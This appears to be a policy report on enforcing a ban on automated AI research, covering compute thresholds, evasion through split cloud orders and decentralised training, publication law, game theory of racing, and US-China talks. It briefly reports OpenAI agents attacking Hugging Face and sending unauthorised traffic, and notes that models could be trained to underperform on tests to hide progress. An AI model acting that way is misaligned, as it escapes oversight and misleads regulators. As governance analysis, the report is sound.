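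All this takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. Ten hours on one H100 is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is nearly five million times as much. The combined clause's limit of 10²³ FLOP a month would allow about 7,000 of these runs, so few university groups would come near it.

### Do small results carry over to large models?

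Agents' discoveries carry over to somewhat larger models. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "autoresearch", a simple program that has an agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. Of roughly 700 attempts, 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%. The gains held on a model with twice as many layers, but a frontier model is many thousands of times larger than that.

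*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of two leading open-weight models. Barnett estimates that human researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about as much as three *PostTrainBench* runs.

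Barnett, who works at MIRI, counted only published experiments, so he left out failures and much of the later testing on large models. He found that the computation used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than most universities can run.

An earlier study estimated that better methods made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seems to have come from two changes whose benefit grows with computing power. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was "Chinchilla scaling", a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data.

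In one set of experiments, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations.

The two studies are compatible. The transformer could be discovered with little compute because its advantage already showed on small models, but large developers gained the most from it. A small laboratory would probably not have found Chinchilla scaling, because at small scale it performs about as well as the rule it replaced. The older rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. Small groups can therefore make some of the most important discoveries but miss others, and developers with large data centres benefit most even from the discoveries that small groups make.

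### Chips, cloud accounts and repositories

Chip registration would do little to stop small-scale research. Scher and colleagues' agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and half of the innovations Barnett studied required eight or fewer. But 16 H100s couldn't produce a frontier model. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would take six months to reach, and sets a general cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take them more than five years. Governments could lower the registration limit to two or three chips, but they would then have to inspect thousands of ordinary laboratories.

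Many small developers rent chips instead of owning them, so a law could require cloud companies to check customers' identities and report large orders. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule like this for foreign customers in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer could split a training run between several providers to keep each part below the reporting limit. Providers could catch some of this by pooling their records. But research on small models doesn't need a large order, and a cloud company couldn't tell whether $30 of chip time was for a banned experiment or a student's homework.

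Companies that sell access to closed models are better placed to notice automated AI research, because they can see what customers ask their agents to do. They could refuse requests to run training experiments, but customers would then have a reason to switch to an open-weight model, and *TrainExplorer* suggests they might lose little by switching.

A law could also make sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub remove research agents and the models that run them. This would work badly for anything already released, because people keep copies. For new models, the law could require developers to test how well a model does AI research before they publish its parameters. However, GLM-5.3's score rose by about a third when outsiders trained it further, so a pre-release test could badly underestimate a model's later abilities. To allow for this, the law would have to set the maximum permitted score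 well below the level considered dangerous, and a limit that low would end the release of strong open-weight models.

### Grants, conferences and courts

Universities are easier to influence than anonymous programmers because they have more to lose. A government could refuse grants to any group that breaks the ban, as the United States did with gain-of-function research. Most universities would obey, but grant conditions wouldn't affect companies such as Amazon and Alibaba, or the academics they pay.

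Conferences already set rules for submissions. An ICLR workshop refused papers written by AI and required authors to disclose their funding and any AI-generated material. It could also refuse results from banned experiments, but researchers could still post them online.

In 2011, advisers to the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The journals held the papers back for months, then published both in 2012 after the advisers saw revised versions and changed their minds. Editors could delay publication because few people had the manuscripts. Machine learning editors rarely have that option, because researchers usually post a paper before any editor has accepted it.

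Criminal penalties would deter professors and registered companies, who have careers and assets to protect, more than someone who works under a pseudonym and doesn't expect to be inspected. If prosecutors caught only one offender in a thousand, the law would mostly stop the researchers who publish openly and are easiest to monitor. Prosecutors could achieve more with a narrow offence, such as secretly running a large cluster, than with one that covers every small experiment.

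### Training without a data centre

MIRI's treaty restricts research on decentralised training because its enforcement depends on finding large clusters of chips. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a way to train over slower connections. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before the machines average their copies, which divides the traffic by 500.

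Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Volunteers have also contributed home computers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a group that took 22 days to finish a training run that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. It also proposes a way for participants to train a model together without any of them holding a complete copy, so police who seized one machine would get only a fragment of the model.

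*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of small actors could train capable models. If a good gaming card does a sixth of the work of an H100, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 6,000 cards running for a month, even with perfect connections between them. An illegal project would have to recruit the owners of those cards without any of them telling the authorities.

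*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that registering clusters, as MIRI proposes, makes evasion much harder to carry out and easier to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives weight to the more pessimistic view that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade.

The basic methods for decentralized training have been public for years, so a research ban could only stop people from improving them. It would also affect large companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that Microsoft, Google and others are linking their own data centres to split one huge training run between, say, ten sites, which makes it easier to find enough electricity. Such sites are too big to hide, so a narrower rule could allow research on linking registered data centres and restrict only methods for home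 computers, though many of the same ideas would serve both.

### Would a publication ban survive in court?

If a university team finds a better training method using a few chips, a government that wants to contain the method has to stop the team from publishing it. American courts have considered similar restrictions in two areas, nuclear secrets and encryption, but have not fully settled whether the government can impose them.

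The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 introduced the "born secret" rule, which can make even a private citizen's ideas about nuclear weapons secret. In 1979, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland, who had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. The case shows that a judge may block publication when the stakes are high enough, but that the information may still get out.

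The US government can also order inventors to keep a patent application secret. According to the notes to *If Anyone Builds It*, the government has issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. The orders don't affect programmers who release their code without applying for a patent.

In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. Posting it online counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish his encryption program, sued. In 1999, an appeals court ruled that source code is a form of speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. In 2000, another appeals court agreed in *Junger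 v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but didn't decide whether the rules violated it.

Courts have also allowed some limits on code. In 2001, an appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

A law against running banned experiments would probably be the easiest to defend, since it regulates conduct. A ban on releasing a model's parameters would be more doubtful. Parameters are closer to the DVD program than to an essay, because nobody reads billions of numbers for the ideas in them, but the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on this. A ban on papers or lectures that explain a training method would be the hardest to defend, and MIRI's treaty would require one.

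Other countries protect research more explicitly. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, but its constitutional court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops in 2010. A German government might therefore be able to restrict dangerous AI research if it could show that the danger was serious enough.

### Would the dangerous work stop or move?

Some supporters of a ban would exempt small actors. They can argue that superintelligence will probably take a huge amount of computing power, so a law that binds every large developer would cover the work that could produce it. The exemption would also avoid most of the problems involving universities and free speech. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this view, because they suggest that most of the gains from better methods go to developers with a lot of computing power.

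Others would expect an exemption to move the research elsewhere. A company banned from running research agents could pay 50 university groups to run them, each below the limit, and use whatever they publish. A law could count research that a company funds towards the company's own limit. But it couldn't easily stop companies from reading papers by groups they don't fund, and Barnett's results suggest that some of those papers would be valuable.

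Small actors might also build dangerous models one day. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can do about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, roughly 340 times less than GPT-5's estimated training compute. If training methods become about 2.5 times more efficient each year, as the 22,000-fold estimate implies, then in a little over six years a one-year run on those chips could produce a model as good as GPT-5. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, at most 1.5-fold a year, reaching that point would take about 14 years or more.

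The faster figure may be more accurate. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, using an estimated tenth of the computing power. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have gained some of that efficiency by learning from closed models. If so, a ban that stopped closed models from improving would also slow the open ones.

The choice between these positions therefore depends on how much a method that agents find on a few chips still helps in a model thousands of times larger. It also depends on how quickly the computing power needed for new discoveries is rising, and on whether small developers can keep up without closed models to learn from. Researchers could measure the first of these directly by testing a sample of agents' discoveries at several model sizes. Large developers probably have some of this data already, since they routinely try ideas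 on small models first.

If small discoveries do carry over to large training runs, governments could regulate those runs instead of policing every university. They could extend to all of them the approved-methods rule that Scher and colleagues propose for medium-sized runs. A student could then discover and publish a better method, but no large developer could use it until a regulator had approved it. This rule would stop working if a discovery cut the computing power needed for training so much that a dangerous model no longer required a large run.

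## Would rivals accept a ban, or only a weaker rule?

A company that stops automated research while its rivals continue may fall behind without making the world any safer. By late 2026, the heads of several leading American developers favoured a slower pace, and the United States and China had begun to discuss the risks of AI. But neither the companies nor the two governments had accepted a binding limit on automated research. Whether they ever do depends partly on how dangerous they believe such research is.

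### When does restraint pay?

Conitzer's November 2026 paper models the choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player who starts gains 1, but each start causes expected damage *d* to each player. If neither starts, both get 0.

If both players start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2*d*. At the other extreme, the second start adds no damage, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and each player gets 1 − *d*. The table shows one player's result in four cases that Conitzer works through. The game is symmetrical, so the same table applies to the rival.

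| Expected damage | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 3/2, does not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the damage is 1/4, both players do best to start, and both prefer this to mutual restraint, so neither would want a ban.

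When it is 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the rival does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, but a penalty of more than 1/4 would. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5, which is two and a half times the whole benefit of starting.

If each player who starts adds 3/2 to the total damage, starting leaves that player worse off, so a selfish player who understands the danger will refrain even without a ban.

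The last case has two stable outcomes. If the rival refrains, starting leaves you 1/2 worse off, so you refrain too. If the rival starts, you face the danger anyway, so you start too and get the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would give up candles if living there alone, but sees no point while the other keeps lighting them. People sometimes argue for starting self-improvement on the grounds that someone else will do it anyway, and Conitzer thinks this case is closer to that argument than the prisoner's dilemma is.

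In this last case, starting is your better option if you think there is more than a one-in-three chance that your rival will start. If the damage were 10 instead of 3/2, you would need to be more than 90% sure that your rival will start. A ban could therefore work here mainly by reassuring each side about the other, with much lighter penalties than in the prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer also notes that a clear red line could make starting self-improvement a definite decision instead of a gradual slide.

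He suspects the truth lies between his two assumptions about damage. If the second start did half as much damage as the first, the players would face a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is between 2/3 and 1, there would be two stable outcomes when *d* is between 1 and 2, and both players would refrain when *d* is above 2.

More detailed models show a similar pattern. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The further the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome is stable. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and keeping pace would raise them by 5%. Both would earn more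 by keeping pace if racing brought a risk of disaster above roughly 5% a year. But over some range of risk, they could still race because each expects the other to.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives thresholds for a game in which developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Mutual safety is stable only if unsafe development would ruin the developer at least 52% of the time. Mutual unsafe development stays stable until the chance of ruin reaches 92%. These thresholds depend on the game's prizes, but they show how high the risk may have to be before self-interest alone makes racers careful.

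All these results assume the players agree about the risk. In Conitzer's game, a player who puts the damage at 1/4 will start no matter what the others do. A more worried rival may then start too, if it thinks a second start would add little damage. So a ban between rivals probably requires them to agree roughly on the danger. That is difficult when, as Conitzer says, nobody really understands the risks of self-improvement.

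### What the companies did

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In three of the four cases in the table, a player whose rival has started does better by starting too, so a company that expects its rivals to continue has good reason not to commit to a pause.

OpenAI temporarily paused some training that summer. At a security conference in August, two of its staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). This is weak evidence that a company would pause because of a shared danger, because OpenAI's own agents had just attacked Hugging Face and carrying on as before threatened OpenAI itself. Even then, other work soon took up most of the computing power freed by the pause.

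In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to Rep. George Whitesides's office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not agree to do so.

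Dario Amodei went further in September, writing that the industry must slow the improvement of its most capable models. The essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", also contained his pledge to admit embedded evaluators. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Amodei thought that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

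Financial commitments also make it harder to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A long pause would be very expensive for a company with such commitments, even if its rivals paused too.

Some critics distrust the companies' support for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of today's leaders. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' advantage, so their support for one doesn't prove they are worried about safety, though it suggests they would comply more readily than a company trying to catch up.

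### What the two governments did

The US administration refused to slow down. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Donald Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that people have to watch it and be careful. The administration calls AI in general "SI", for super intelligence. In Conitzer's terms, Trump seems to think the damage would be low enough that starting is the best choice whatever China does.

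AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a defence has another reason to reject a ban, even if it thinks the research is dangerous.

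Still, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the United States later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

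Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI always to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that rent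 advanced chips abroad.

The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. At the start of December 2026, the known results were the talks, a planned incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, none of which limits automated AI research. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

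Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes a freeze hard to negotiate, because China would have to accept second place for as long as the freeze lasted.

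An incident channel could still make a stronger agreement easier to reach later, because two governments that saw the same alarming incidents might come closer to agreeing on the danger. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

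### How long can one side wait?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a leading country and a follower, both of which can pause capability research while continuing safety research. When both race at full speed, 80% of runs end in catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts this to 29%, and the same pause by both cuts it to 27%. The leader could therefore get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause without an agreement.

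But in the simulation, the follower overtakes if the leader waits more than 12 months, so a longer pause has to be mutual. A 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk to 7%, assuming the danger ends once the first country gets through its AI takeoff. If the follower's takeoff still goes ahead, the risk stays at 79%, almost as high as with no pause. These percentages come from the model's assumptions. But if every new superintelligence is a separate danger, a temporary pause does little unless it leads to rules that also cover countries that reach superintelligence later.

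### Restraint by threat

If neither side trusts the other's promises, each could threaten to wreck the other's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a dangerous bid for dominance in AI could sabotage the project, for example by attacking its data centres, and the threat of sabotage might deter the rival from trying.

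Conitzer's game suggests how severe the threat of sabotage would have to be. Suppose the damage is 3/4 and adds up, so a player who starts alone gains 1/4. If sabotage only stopped the project, starting would still be worthwhile, because the player would lose nothing if the project failed. If sabotage succeeded half the time and also destroyed equipment, starting would be a bad bet only if the loss exceeded 1/4. Wrecking a large data centre could easily cause a loss that large.

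This form of deterrence doesn't require a treaty or trust, but it depends on spies who can tell when a rival is automating its research, which is hard to see from outside a data centre. A mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers, and any attack could end inspections, as happened in Iran. The threat also doesn't restrain two companies racing each other in the same country.

Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could give rivals a reason to strike first. They suggest that countries decide in advance whether and how they would deter each other's automated research, and make that clear. A deterrent threat makes most sense as support for an agreed limit, because the other side then knows which act would provoke an attack.

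### What would the weaker rules prevent?

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act a month after the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute, to track how well AI systems do AI research by themselves. Federal testing of models before release would have to cover this ability. Evaluators could also ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

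The bill would give the US government information it lacks, but it would let the government request figures, which is weaker than requiring companies to report them. Whitesides's office describes no limit on automated research and no power to stop it, so a company could tell the government that AI now did all its research and continue the work.

Chan and colleagues propose much more in their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want governments to consider mandatory, standardised reports to officials and outside auditors. These would cover how much research is done by AI, how fast methods are improving, and how a company divides its spending between staff, experiments and running research agents. The spending figures would help settle whether automated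 research can sustain its own acceleration. Auditors might also test systems before a company uses them internally.

Besides disclosure, the paper suggests conditions for continuing development, such as adequate monitoring of research agents, and emergency options for pausing particular research workloads. It doesn't call for a ban, and it warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

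A pause trigger would turn one of those conditions into an automatic stop. For example, a law could require a company to halt automated research if AI had doubled the company's pace of progress, and let it resume once auditors confirmed that staff could still oversee the work. Rivals who disagree about the danger might accept this more easily than a ban. A government that sees a 5% chance of reaching the trigger would expect to lose only a twentieth as much from it as from a pause of the same length today.

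The trigger would be hard to measure in time, since METR's estimate for Anthropic came only after about a year of faster progress. The first company to reach the trigger would probably be the leader, which would have the most to gain from disputing the figures.

A limit on the pace of progress would let a company use any amount of automation as long as its models did not improve too quickly. Suppose a law let a company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by seven points every six months, about the recent pace of the top score. A company improving twice as fast would reach the limit in three months and then have to wait another three. The wait would give inspectors and safety researchers more time, which is also the purpose of pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

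However, the company could keep experimenting while it waited and save up discoveries for a sudden jump if the limit lapsed. It could also hide progress by training models to do badly on the tests. Even a limit that worked perfectly would eventually allow superintelligence.

| Rule | What it would prevent | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Some official ignorance about automation | All automated research |
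| Mandatory reports and auditors | Most secrecy, if companies report honestly | All automated research |
| Pause trigger | Automated research above a measured level, for a time | Research below that level, and any speed-up the measure misses |
| Limit on pace | Sudden jumps in capability | Steady progress to superintelligence, and a growing stock of unused discoveries |
| Ban on automated AI research | Large-scale research led by AI | Human research, bigger models and other routes |

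Only the last three rules would directly slow anyone down. A ban would take effect earliest, but it would require rivals to give up the most before they agree on how dangerous the research is.

### Should disclosure come first?

The strongest argument for starting with disclosure is that one side can do it without falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each developer to publish who has the power to stop a project and how long its systems take to build and to check. Publishing this reveals little that would help a competitor and doesn't require the developer to slow down. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But a list of well-known safeguards may leave out first steps that never led to anything further.

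Disclosure could also make later restraint more stable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the version of Conitzer's game with two stable outcomes, a player who can see that the rival has not started has no reason to start. The reports would also provide the figures needed to set a sensible limit. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed clearly preferred transparency.

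One objection is that disclosure alone does not stop a project. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, the company was still free to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders who can ask questions and publish their findings still can't halt a project. People can also receive information without understanding it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

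Disclosure might even speed up the race, since a report is reassuring only if it shows that rivals are holding back. Anyone who learns that a rival has already started has more reason to start too, and a report that one company has doubled its pace could push the others to automate faster. This is a serious problem in 2026, because the leading companies have already automated much of their work.

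Starting with disclosure would also delay any limit. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their responses in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal lawmaking. If Congress spent two years collecting reports and another two debating a limit, the limit could come too late.

A disclosure law could reduce this risk by specifying from the start what happens if the reported figures reach a set level. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that stock exchanges decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. A law on automated research could likewise require companies to start reporting immediately and impose a pause when the figures reach that level, unless the legislature votes to lift the pause. Companies would know the rule before they knew which of them it would stop first. Sceptics could accept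 it if they expected the figures to stay low, but supporters of a ban would have to accept that automated research could continue until the pause took effect.
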